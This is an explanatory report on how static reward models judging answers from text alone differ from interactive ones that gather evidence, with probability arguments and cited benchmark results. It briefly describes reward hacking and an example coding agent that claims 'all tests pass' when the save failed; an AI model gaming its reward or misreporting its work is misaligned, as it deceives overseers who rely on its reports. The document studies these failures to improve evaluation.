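# Static and interactive reward models: what a judge can and cannot know from a question and an answer alone

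## Reward models, and what makes one static or interactive

A reward model is a program, now usually a language model, that scores or ranks the outputs of another model, called the policy. Given a question and one or more candidate answers, it returns a number, a preference between two candidates, or a written verdict. Developers use the result to choose answers for users or to train the policy. They need reward models because nobody can write a formula for most of what people want from a language model. No short program can compute whether an explanation is clear or a summary is faithful, but a person can usually pick the better of two summaries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), therefore treats the reward model as an imperfect proxy for the real objective, one that compresses many human choices into a signal an optimizer can use.

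A static reward model judges an answer from the question and the answer alone. An interactive reward model can gather more evidence first, for example by running a search, executing the code it has to grade, enlarging part of a chart, or opening the settings menu that an AI agent claims to have changed. This distinction is hard to apply to actual systems, and the field's usual terms don't help much because they classify reward models by other features.

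### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to one question, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The policy itself does not change. For example, *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) drew 32 answers per instruction and used reward models to pick among them.

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable, often over thousands of batches. The policy can also raise its scores by exploiting the reward model's faults, which is called reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually add a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen earlier copy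 of itself.

Data filtering lies somewhere between. The policy writes several answers to each of many prompts (10 to 30 or more in successful cases, by Lambert's account), the reward model scores them, and developers fine-tune the policy on the best. Developers can choose the best answers in different ways. In Lambert's toy example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top answer for each prompt yields scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while taking the top five answers overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and drops the fifth prompt. Reward models can also label pairs of answers as better and worse, and a method called direct preference optimization then trains the policy directly on the pairs.

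A false acceptance is a wrong output that the reward model scores as right. Its harm depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring output, so if a wrong answer has the highest score among 32 samples, the user receives it even when the other 31 are sound. In reinforcement learning and data filtering, the policy learns to produce the wrong answer.

### From preferences to numbers

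The standard recipe for training a reward model starts from comparisons. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of preference from 1952, supposes that every answer has a hidden strength and that the choices people make are noisy reflections of it. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

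P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to minimize −log P for the answer the annotator chose, averaged over all comparisons.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.20, and training changes the scores little. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −ln 0.18, about 1.70, and training lowers A's score and raises B's.

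The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so no particular score means "correct". Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the training objective also doesn't determine how a 0.7 on one prompt compares with a 0.7 on another, yet the top-five-overall filter relies on that comparison. The formula also describes only preference, so if A and B both repeat the same false claim, the model still predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 0.82, and best-of-N selection still picks one of the answers.

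### Numbers, verdicts, pairs and steps

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the last word of the answer into a single number. Researchers call these models scalar or discriminative. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and uses it to write out a verdict. A language model used this way is called a judge. An influential prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench instructs the judge to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, explain its judgment briefly, ignore the length and order of the answers, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie.

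Generative models can produce numbers too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) divides them into critique-based models, which give their verdict in text, and probability-based ones. *GRAM* (2025) describes a probability-based model that reads a prompt and two answers, then predicts a label for the better answer. The probability it assigns to that label is the reward.

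Developers can train a judge to write critiques as well as prompt it to. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common method. The judge writes several verdicts on the same pair of answers. Each verdict scores 1 if its letter matches the human label and 0 if it does not, and training favors the verdicts that score above the group's average. Because only the letter is scored, a verdict with a correct letter and a faulty critique still scores 1, and the same paper reports that the outcomes and reasoning of such judges do diverge.

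Whether judges beat scalar models depends on the judge and the test. Lambert writes that generative reward models tend to score lower than conventional ones on the standard benchmarks. Peng and colleagues tested for factual accuracy and for following explicit constraints. In their tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.1 percent overall as a judge, while the best conventional reward model they tried scored 59.2 percent. GPT-4o, also used as a judge, scored 56.3 percent.

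Pointwise judging scores each answer on its own, and pairwise judging compares two at a time. A Bradley-Terry model learns from pairs but scores answers one at a time in use. *RewardAnything* (2025) puts the number of calls on the order of n for pointwise scoring and n squared for pairwise comparison. With 32 candidates, that means 32 scores or, if every pair is compared, 496 comparisons, which takes a lot of compute if each comparison involves pages of written reasoning. The paper also argues that pointwise scoring overlooks relative differences between answers.

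A reward model can also judge parts of an answer separately. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution ends in the right result. A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning, because a language model can reach a correct result through incorrect steps.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies reward models by these same features: base architecture, reward format, whether scoring is pointwise or pairwise, and whether it applies to whole outputs or single steps. It does not classify them by where they get their evidence. A scalar model and a judge that writes a long critique can both work from the same text.

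### The two definitions

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, supply notation for this missing feature. A judge with fixed context computes

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the output under judgment, C is everything supplied along with it and ŷ is the verdict. The output may be an answer, a summary or a recorded run, that is, the log of an AI agent's actions, screenshots and reasoning on a task. The context C can hold the question, a grading rubric, worked examples or a reference answer. The point of the notation is that J has no third argument. Whatever the judge produces comes from x, from C and from its own weights.

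An active judge goes through a loop before it decides:

```
choose an action:      a_t ~ π(· | s_t)
receive the result:    o_t = Ω(a_t)
update the state:      s_(t+1) = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)
give the verdict:      ŷ = g(s_T)
```

The starting state s_0 holds the output x and any initial context. At each turn t, the judge picks an action a_t by a rule π, which may be random and is separate from the policy being judged. The function Ω represents whatever responds to the action, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a live computer, and returns an observation o_t. The judge uses the function u to update its state with o_t, and after T turns the function g maps the final state to a verdict. The notation allows the judge to choose T or a designer to fix it, even at one.

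Suppose an agent was asked to switch on a computer's Do Not Disturb mode, and the recorded run shows some clicks in a settings panel and ends on an empty desktop. A static judge has to decide from the clicks whether the setting took effect. An interactive judge can reopen the panel (a_0), receive a screenshot in which the switch is off (o_0), and fail the run. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), which is about agents that operate graphical interfaces and is a different paper from the 2025 one with the same short title, describes the static judge's problem as partial observation of the state, because the log records only part of the machine's state. In *VeriCUA* (2026), which concerns the same kind of agent, the judge determines T itself by choosing whether to probe again or stop and give its verdict. Its training reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and whether it probed at all.

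In this report, a static reward model is one whose verdict depends only on the material supplied to it and on what its weights contain. An interactive reward model, which many papers call "agentic", can take actions to gather new evidence before it gives its verdict. We can classify most reward models by imagining that x and C stay fixed while something else in the world changes, such as a file on the agent's disk or today's version of a web page. The reward model is static if no such change could alter its verdict or, for a judge that samples its words at random, the probability of each verdict.

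A judge can get a verdict wrong because it lacks evidence, meaning that the supplied material and its own knowledge don't settle whether the output is right. It can also have enough evidence but fail to work out the answer, which this report calls missing computation. Longer reasoning can supply missing computation but not missing evidence, though it may well produce a more fluent guess. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) mentions chain of thought (reasoning written out in steps) and document retrieval together as techniques that generative reward models can incorporate. Chain of thought can help with missing computation, and retrieval with missing evidence.

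### Hard cases

The table gives the rulings, next to those that follow from the survey's criteria. The reasons take longer.

| Procedure | What it adds when the verdict is made | Kind | Agent-as-a-Judge for You and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning without tools | Computation | Static | No |
| Reference answer in the context | Nothing the judge fetched itself | Static | No |
| Majority vote over repeated verdicts | Computation | Static | No |
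| A score for each reasoning step | Computation | Static | Not listed |
| Fixed retrieval before the verdict | Evidence | Interactive | Yes |
| Unit test that the judge runs | Evidence, or computation the model does badly | Interactive | Yes |
| Judges who debate without tools | Computation | Static | Yes |

A judge that reasons at length can redo a sum, notice that the fourth step of a proof contradicts the second, or recall a fact it would have missed in a quick verdict. But all of this reasoning derives from x, C and the weights, so making it longer can't supply information that is in none of them, such as the date of a particular meeting.

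A reference answer, a known correct answer given to the judge for comparison, is evidence, and often decisive, but somebody else collected it and placed it in C. Judges also don't always use the evidence they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen judges questions with reference answers and told them to grade by the reference. They then swapped the references for wrong ones. For example, they might replace the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with a random person. The judge should then pass an answer that matches the new reference and fail one that matches the old, which takes little more than comparing names. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0 to 36.2 percent, which is worse than chance.

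The cause seems to lie in the judge's weights. When Lee and colleagues used the judge's own answer to the question as the new reference, the drop almost disappeared. They call the failure a fundamental limitation and report that larger models were not reliably better and that prompting remedies, including chain of thought, did not fix it. A milder reading is possible, because GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points in any of eight conditions, and on the science questions the ordinary Qwen-3-30B fell to 49.3 percent while its reasoning version held at 85.2. The two Qwen versions presumably also differ in training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, the result is consistent with missing computation, since the evidence was in the context and a judge that processed it more thoroughly recovered most of the loss.

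Majority voting samples the same judge several times and takes the most common verdict. If each verdict is right with probability 0.7 and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.784, so voting reduces random errors. But it can't supply a decisive fact that the judge lacks, because every sample lacks it too. If the judge's guesses without that fact are each right with probability 0.4, voting makes the result less accurate, and a majority of three is right with probability 0.352.

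A process reward model estimates the probability that step i is valid given the prompt and the steps before it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) likewise describes the inputs as a problem and a partial solution. Such a model may return twenty scores where an outcome model returns one, which helps to locate an error of reasoning, but it reads the same text. If the first step uses a false statistic and the other nineteen follow from it correctly, nothing in the later steps will reveal the error. Lambert notes that the labels for the steps can come from letting a model continue a solution from an intermediate point and recording how it ends. That is a kind of experiment on the step, but it happens only during training. The finished model scores a new step using the text and what it learned in training, without running the experiment again.

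Whether a fixed retrieval pipeline is static or interactive depends on how much of it one counts as the reward model. Suppose a system always sends the claims of an answer to a search engine, pastes the top results into the prompt and then asks a language model for a verdict. The language model computes J(x, C) and is static. The pipeline as a whole is interactive, because it takes an action and receives an observation, and a change to the web could change its verdict. Documents that came with the question, by contrast, belong to C, because someone chose them before the answer existed and so can't have chosen them to test its claims.

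A pipeline like this is interactive in the weakest way, because no result changes what happens next. You et al. distinguish three degrees of control: the judge follows a prescribed procedure, makes a plan after reading the case, or revises its plan based on the results of its checks. They count all three as interactive, as this report does. A judge that revises its plan can follow up a suspicious search result with a more specific query, which a prescribed pipeline cannot do.

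A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A judge is interactive if it runs the test itself, and static if it only reads a test log that someone pasted into the context. If the test result goes straight to the optimizer, with no language model to interpret it, there is no judge. Lambert discusses that arrangement as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the survey by You and colleagues likewise excludes standalone automatic provers.

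Running code is also hard to classify as static or interactive, because it can supply either missing computation or missing evidence. RewardAgent, built by Peng and colleagues, turns a constraint such as a length limit into a Python script, runs the script on the answer and receives a 0 or a 1. The text already determines its own length, and no change in the world would alter it, so the thought experiment above would strictly make this check static. It makes more sense to call it interactive, because the verdict uses an observation that the judge's weights did not generate, although the script supplies missing computation rather than missing evidence. If the code under test reads a database or depends on the library version on the server, the text alone does not determine the result, and running the code supplies missing evidence.

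Calling a reward model "agentic" does not determine whether it is static or interactive, and RewardAgent's factual check can be either. The system finds the points on which two answers disagree, writes queries about them, gathers evidence and scores both answers against it. By default, the evidence comes from the language model's own knowledge, so the judge writes the passages it then consults. The check is static in this setting, however many modules it has, and becomes interactive when the evidence comes from a search engine instead.

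The remaining case is a panel of judges that read one another's critiques and revise their scores without any tools. One judge may point out a slip that another overlooked, which is useful computation. If the panel mixes different models, one model's weights may even contain a fact that the others lack. But if we count the whole panel's weights as the reward model's weights, no new information has come in from outside, and the other judges receive only an assertion that they cannot check.

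You and colleagues draw the survey's boundary more widely, including any procedure in which at least one operation obtains evidence, verifies a specific point, or reassesses a judgment in light of another check's findings or reasons. A fixed round of critique and reassessment qualifies, but personas that score independently and then vote do not. This is reasonable for their purpose of mapping how judges organize their checking, but it means that "Agent-as-a-Judge" includes many systems that are static in the sense used here. By a count of the entries in the survey's tables, only 15 of the 102 components listed for 24 papers on multi-judge systems call a tool or draw on outside evidence. A result about agentic judges in general, such as the survey's finding that their gains are uneven, therefore does not necessarily apply to evidence gathering.

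### Questioning the author instead of checking the claim

"Interactive" has an older meaning in the theory of computation, where an interactive proof lets a weak verifier question a powerful prover about a claim the verifier could not work out alone. AI debate, which Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018, sets two provers against each other. In the formal version in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), provers A and B exchange messages about a common input for k rounds, and a verifier then reads the full transcript and outputs zero or one. The exchange gives the verifier testimony from the parties whose claims are at issue, in the hope that an honest prover will defeat a dishonest one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) objects that this assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and develops proofs with a single prover. In both schemes, evidence about the world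 comes from an oracle, a source outside the computation that answers queries, such as human judgment or the web. A verifier that queries the oracle, rather than only reading the transcript, checks evidence much as an interactive reward model does. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), experiments with language models in all the roles have shown some positive signs that debate makes judgments more accurate. But debate needs provers who keep answering, while an interactive reward model can open the file after the policy has finished.

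## Why a question and an answer can be too little to judge by

A coding agent does the same task on two computers and ends both runs by writing, "The file was saved and all tests pass." This is true on the first computer, but on the second the disk was full, the save failed, and half the tests never ran. If the log holds only the agent's commands and its closing message, the two logs are identical. A static judge then has to treat the runs alike, although the first deserves a high reward and the second a low one. A judge that can open the file and rerun the tests can tell them apart.

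The general argument has four premises:

1. The right reward depends on some fact.
2. The question and the answer do not determine that fact.
3. The judge does not already know it.
4. The judge can make a check that reveals the fact reliably enough.

If all four hold, a judge that checks can reach a lower error rate than any static judge, though it may not if it misreads its evidence. You et al. call much the same problem a "closed-world limit". The judge lacks either a state of the world that nobody recorded, such as a database entry, or a fact outside its knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

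### The ceiling on static accuracy

Write z for the material supplied to the judge and η(z) for the probability that the output is right given z. Suppose that 70 percent of the runs that end with the agent's message really did save the file and pass the tests, so η(z) = 0.7. A judge that accepts all of these runs gives the correct verdict 70 percent of the time, and a judge that rejects them all does so 30 percent of the time. Accepting seven in ten at random is worse than accepting all of them, since the verdict is then correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. In general, a judge that accepts z with probability g is correct with probability

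g · η(z) + (1 − g) · (1 − η(z))

This is a weighted average of η(z) and 1 − η(z), so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Averaging over all the material the judge will meet gives

expected accuracy of any static judge ≤ E[max(η(z), 1 − η(z))]

If three kinds of message are equally common, with η at 0.7, 0.95 and 0.5, the ceiling is their average, about 0.72. A better prompt can bring a judge closer to that ceiling but can't raise it.

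The remaining error, E[min(η, 1 − η)], is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier can achieve. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate it without training a classifier, by averaging the smaller of the two class probabilities over many items. They also show that noise in those probabilities biases the estimate. Measuring the ceiling for a real judge on a given task is therefore harder than proving that one exists, because most recorded runs occur only once. A single run gives a label of 0 or 1 rather than a probability such as 0.7. If that label is used as the probability, the smaller class probability is 0 for every item, so the naive estimate puts the Bayes error at zero and the ceiling at 100 percent.

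The definition of η needs one adjustment for facts that never change. A footballer's year of birth is the same in every run, so a function with the year built in always gives the right verdict, but the judge in use may not have the year stored in its weights. For fixed facts, η should therefore be the probability given z and whatever the judge's weights contain.

### What a check adds

Let e be the result of a check, and η(z, e) the probability that the output is right given both z and e. Before the check, nobody knows which result will come, but the average of η(z, e) over the possible results must equal η(z). The function max(η, 1 − η) is V-shaped, with its lowest point at one half, and is therefore convex. The average value of a convex function is never below its value at the average, so

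E[max(η(z, e), 1 − η(z, e)) | z] ≥ max(η(z), 1 − η(z))

The left side is the ceiling with the check and the right side is the ceiling without it. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the same short proof from convexity for decisions of any kind. More simply, the check cannot lower the ceiling because an ideal judge could ignore the result and be as accurate as before. Such a judge knows these probabilities and always picks the more probable verdict, so it changes its verdict only when the evidence makes another one more probable.

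Suppose the judge of the coding agent reruns the tests and reopens the file, and this check is correct 95 percent of the time, whether or not the work is sound. A passed check then raises the probability that the work is sound from η(z) = 0.7 to 0.98, and a failed check lowers it to 0.11. The ideal judge follows the check in both cases, so its accuracy rises from 70 to 95 percent.

The same check is worthless if 98 percent of such messages are true. A failed check then leaves a probability of 0.72 that the work is sound, because false messages are so rare that most failed checks are errors. The ideal judge accepts the work anyway and is right 98 percent of the time, as it would be without the check. "Reliably enough" in the fourth premise therefore means that at least one possible result must reverse the verdict. A check that errs equally often in both directions can reverse the verdict only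 if its error rate is below min(η, 1 − η).

A less ideal judge, which rejects whenever the check fails, scores 95 percent where a judge with no tools would have scored 98. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), information can't hurt an agent who is free to ignore it, but it can hurt one who has to act on it, as this judge does. (The paper proves that such harm is possible for a cautious decision rule that guards against the worst of several probability estimates, but the example shows that it also happens with ordinary probabilities.) In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) need a similar condition, which they call optional ignorance, to prove that extra input never makes prediction harder. For every prediction a model could make, some available model must make that same prediction whatever the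 input. A language model with a search result in its context is not guaranteed to meet this condition. It may give a bad result too much weight or, like the judges that Lee and colleagues gave altered reference answers, fail to act on the evidence at all.

A check can mislead even the ideal judge. In the first example this happens in 5 percent of runs, including some that the judge would have got right by ignoring the check. The inequality holds only on average, and it assumes that the judge's choices don't change what it is judging. I. J. Good proved a well-known version of the result in 1967, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists its conditions, one of which is that the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states. A check that deletes a temporary file breaks this condition, and so does a policy that changes its behavior in response to the judge, as policies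 in reinforcement learning do.

### Missing evidence and missing computation

A judge can also fall below its ceiling through missing computation, which longer reasoning can cure. Information theory shows why it can't cure missing evidence. The data processing inequality states that no function t applied to data X can increase what X reveals about another variable Y:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The judge's reasoning is such a function of z and the weights, so it can't contain more information about whether the file exists than they do. The judge may sample some of its words at random, but random choices that don't depend on whether the file exists add no information about it.

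Xu and colleagues point out that this inequality doesn't account for what an observer can compute. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted one, since anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an actual reader until somebody does. Xu and colleagues define a second quantity, usable information, which measures how well a limited class of models can predict Y from X. Computation can increase usable information, as when someone decrypts a message or works through a proof line by line. Decrypting the message won't help a reader predict the plans, though, if it never mentioned them.

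Experiments show that more reasoning helps models with some tasks but not others. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested whether models can find errors in scientific papers, and the detection rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose almost linearly as reasoning effort went from low to medium to high. Many of these errors presumably conflict with something else in the paper, so a model can find more of them by reasoning longer about the text. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to outside sources. At high effort, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three benchmarks.

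Longer reasoning did change how often the models answered. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on one of the benchmarks, 95 percent of its new false answers were to questions it had previously declined. Zhao and colleagues quote a trace in which the model starts with "maybe in 2005", makes up supporting details, and then says "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. In a judge, this kind of reasoning would be harmful because it adds confidence without adding evidence.

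These models were answering questions, not grading answers, and grading may be easier. The results are also less uniform than the title suggests. On the benchmark that needs several steps of reasoning, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percent when its effort rose from low to medium, and nothing more at high effort. This would make sense if the model began by retrieving and combining facts already in its weights, which counts as computation, and then had none left to retrieve.

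### What share of accepted answers is right

Accuracy is not quite what users care about. They see the answers a judge accepts, so they want to know how many of those are right. Let p be the share of all answers that are right, τ the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

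Suppose a static judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a checking judge accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. Both evaluate 1,000 answers.

| Right answers among the 1,000 | Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Static | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| 600 | Checking | 570 | 20 | 97% |
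| 200 | Static | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 200 | Checking | 190 | 40 | 83% |

When most answers are right, the static judge seems reliable. On harder questions, where the policy succeeds one time in five, more than half of the answers the judge accepts are wrong, though its error rates haven't changed. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal the odds beforehand multiplied by τ/f, the rate at which the judge accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. This ratio is 3 for the static judge and 19 for the checking one. At 20 percent the starting odds are 1 to 4, so the static judge raises them only to 3 to 4.

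Nearly all of the gain comes from rejecting wrong answers. If the static judge accepted 95 percent of right answers but was otherwise unchanged, its share on the hard questions would rise from 43 to 44 percent. If it instead accepted only 5 percent of wrong answers, the share would rise to 82 percent. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that use tools to verify answers, proves a related theorem for a simple setting where right and wrong answers are equally common. In that setting, a verifier that rejects more wrong answers always makes best-of-N selection more accurate.

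### Drawing more answers does not help enough

An obvious remedy for a weak judge is persistence. The policy keeps writing answers until the judge accepts one. But suppose every attempt at a question has the same chance of being right. An attempt is accepted and right with probability a = pτ, and accepted at all with probability s = pτ + (1 − p)f. The accepted answer may come on the first attempt, the second or any later one, so the total probability that it is right is

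a + (1 − s)a + (1 − s)²a + … = a/s

which is the share in the table. Each rejection only returns the process to where it began. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, draw the consequence that an imperfect verifier puts an upper bound on accuracy that no compute budget can lift. With at most N attempts the chance of submitting a right answer is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), a formula that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives for a system that submits one of the accepted answers at random and counts an empty result as a failure. For questions on which the policy is right 20 percent of the time, it gives:

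| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is right | Static judge submits a right answer | Checking judge submits a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 43% | 77% |
| No limit | 100% | 43% | 83% |

With a single attempt, the two judges are almost equally useful. The gap between them widens as N grows, because more attempts give wrong answers more chances to be accepted. The checking judge also has a ceiling, but a higher one. A verifier has no ceiling only if it never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), which Stroebl and colleagues say is true of proof checkers and little else.

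The programming benchmark HumanEval has a modest set of unit tests for each task, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more. One experiment used the original tests as the verifier and the fuller set to determine which answers were actually correct. For example, one task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a function that also rounded every number down to an integer, and it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Weaker models produced more of these false acceptances than stronger ones. Some weak models could not match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their passing answers that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate. Running tests is an interactive check, so these results count against poor interactive checks as much as against judges that run none.

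In practice, retrying until a solution is accepted is even less promising than the constant share suggests, because questions differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues model this with values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.87 per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 0.13. The tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. A solution accepted on the first attempt is then right 84 percent of the time, one accepted on the second attempt 58 percent, and one accepted on the third 42 percent, because most easy tasks are accepted early and mostly hard ones remain. If the policy makes only one attempt per task, it submits a right solution on 56 percent of tasks and a wrong one on 11 percent. If it continues until every task has an accepted solution, the figures are 72 and 28 percent. Whether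 that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong solution does. In their experiments, when the penalty for a false acceptance was four times the reward for a right answer, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. False acceptances rose steeply for some model families and gently for others, and they could not explain why. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same tendency, with human experts rechecking accepted answers.

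Developers can also ask the judge several times, or ask several judges, and take the majority verdict. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges on a set of mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them. When most judges share an error, a majority vote amplifies it. Suppose the static judge has a 30 percent false acceptance rate because four in ten wrong answers are plausible, and it accepts each of these three times out of four and always rejects the rest. A majority of three verdicts accepts 97 percent of right answers instead of 90, but also 34 percent of wrong ones instead of 30, and on the hard questions the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 43 to 42 percent. Under Iyengar's condition, voting lowers this share exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The judges met this condition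 on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions, so extra votes are sometimes worth having.

### Objections

The argument does not apply when the right reward depends on no outside fact. Readers may prefer one poem to another for reasons that are all on the page, in which case a judge needs taste more than tools. A developer can also define the reward so that it depends only on the supplied material. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question comes with ten passages, and when none of them contains the answer, the reward model should give a higher score to the response that declines to answer. This requires checking whether the passages support the response's claims, but no knowledge of the law. Models without special training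 did only slightly better than chance on a similar general benchmark, even though it supplied all the evidence they needed. The drawback of this definition is that a faithful summary of a mistaken passage earns full marks for faithfulness. Franzone and colleagues added a separate label for correctness because a response can fit its passages and still get the law wrong.

Mathematics is the usual counterexample to the claim that the question and the answer leave something open. A complete proof contains everything needed to judge it, so a judge that accepts a bad one has made a mistake in computation. A static judge of complete proofs could therefore in principle reach 100 percent accuracy, though it may still gain a great deal from a proof checker, which does the computation without slips. Proofs as people write them are less self-contained. A step may cite a known result from another document,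 and a judge that doesn't know the result lacks the evidence to check that step.

Large models have learned many facts, and for questions about capital cities a search adds nothing. But wrong answers are not a random sample, so a judge that has learned most facts can still miss many errors. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, and the judge can check 900 of them from memory. If the policy is right about 95 percent of those 900 and about half of the 100 more obscure ones, it makes 45 errors that the judge can catch and 50 that it can't, so the judge misses more than half. The policy and the judge plausibly have many of the same gaps because they learn from much the same text. Iyengar reports that two models from different companies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, tend to fail on the same mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. This is evidence about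 difficulty rather than knowledge, so it only suggests that the same holds for facts. No training data can contain a file saved this morning, so a judge can't check claims about that file from memory.

The premise that a useful check exists varies most from task to task. It usually holds for agents that operate computers. The 2026 paper *Agentic Reward Modeling* observes that verifying such an agent's work consists mostly of reading files and web pages, which doesn't change the computer's state, so a judge can repeat the inspection several times on the same machine. For a claim about what two people agreed in an unrecorded conversation, or a prediction about the next decade, there may be nothing to inspect. Evidence can also be unreliable or forged, and preventing an error may not justify the effort of checking.

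Best-of-N selection needs only a ranking, and a judge can often tell which of two answers is better without knowing whether either is true. If the totals add up in only one of two reports of an experiment, the judge can prefer that report without seeing the data. But the same limit applies to rankings. If exactly one of two answers is right, and the first is right with probability π given the text, no static judge picks the right one more often than E[max(π, 1 − π)]. Ranking is easier only where the text reveals more about which answer is better than about whether each is right. And when every candidate is wrong, ranking still selects a wrong answer. Iyengar shows that as the number of candidates grows, the success rate of picking the top score approaches the share of right answers among the very highest-scoring ones. That share may be above or below the a/s of a judge that only accepts or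 rejects, and it will be low if the most polished answers include many confident falsehoods.

A better objection is that a static judge can also abstain. If accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the judge should accept only when η exceeds c/(1 + c). At c = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so it should not accept the coding agent's message at η = 0.7. Abstaining prevents false acceptances without any tools, but it also discards the runs in which the file really was saved, seven for every three bad ones. In reinforcement learning, the policy would get no guidance on these runs. The judge also has to recognize when it has little evidence, and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested became more willing to answer the longer they reasoned, often wrongly. A judge that does recognize its own uncertainty can use it to decide when to run a check, because a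 check is most likely to change the verdict in the cases where the judge would abstain.

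## Where static judgment fails on reasoning and factual claims

Many of the mistakes that static judges make come from missing evidence or missing computation. But a judge can also learn a shortcut in training. If correct answers in its training data usually had some easily spotted feature, such as tidy steps that agree with one another, the judge can rely on that feature instead of checking the answer. Giving it a search engine won't fix this.

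### Scores that barely depend on the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scores of four open reward models for mathematics changed when they altered the input. They used questions ranging from grade-school word problems to olympiad problems, sampled 32 solutions to each, and scored every solution before and after a single change. In some tests they deleted the question, the first or last half of the steps, or everything except the final answer. In others they kept the solution whole but paired it with a different question, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

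Deleting the question changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them more than any other deletion. Random numbers in the question also had a large effect, especially on the grade-school problems. The researchers then used the damaged inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks, with N = 16 for the Qwen policy and N = 8 for the much weaker Llama policy.

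| Policy | Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Different question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama process model, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selection adds only two or three points for the Qwen policy, so the Llama rows are more informative. The Llama reward models keep 71 and 77 percent of their gain when the question is deleted.

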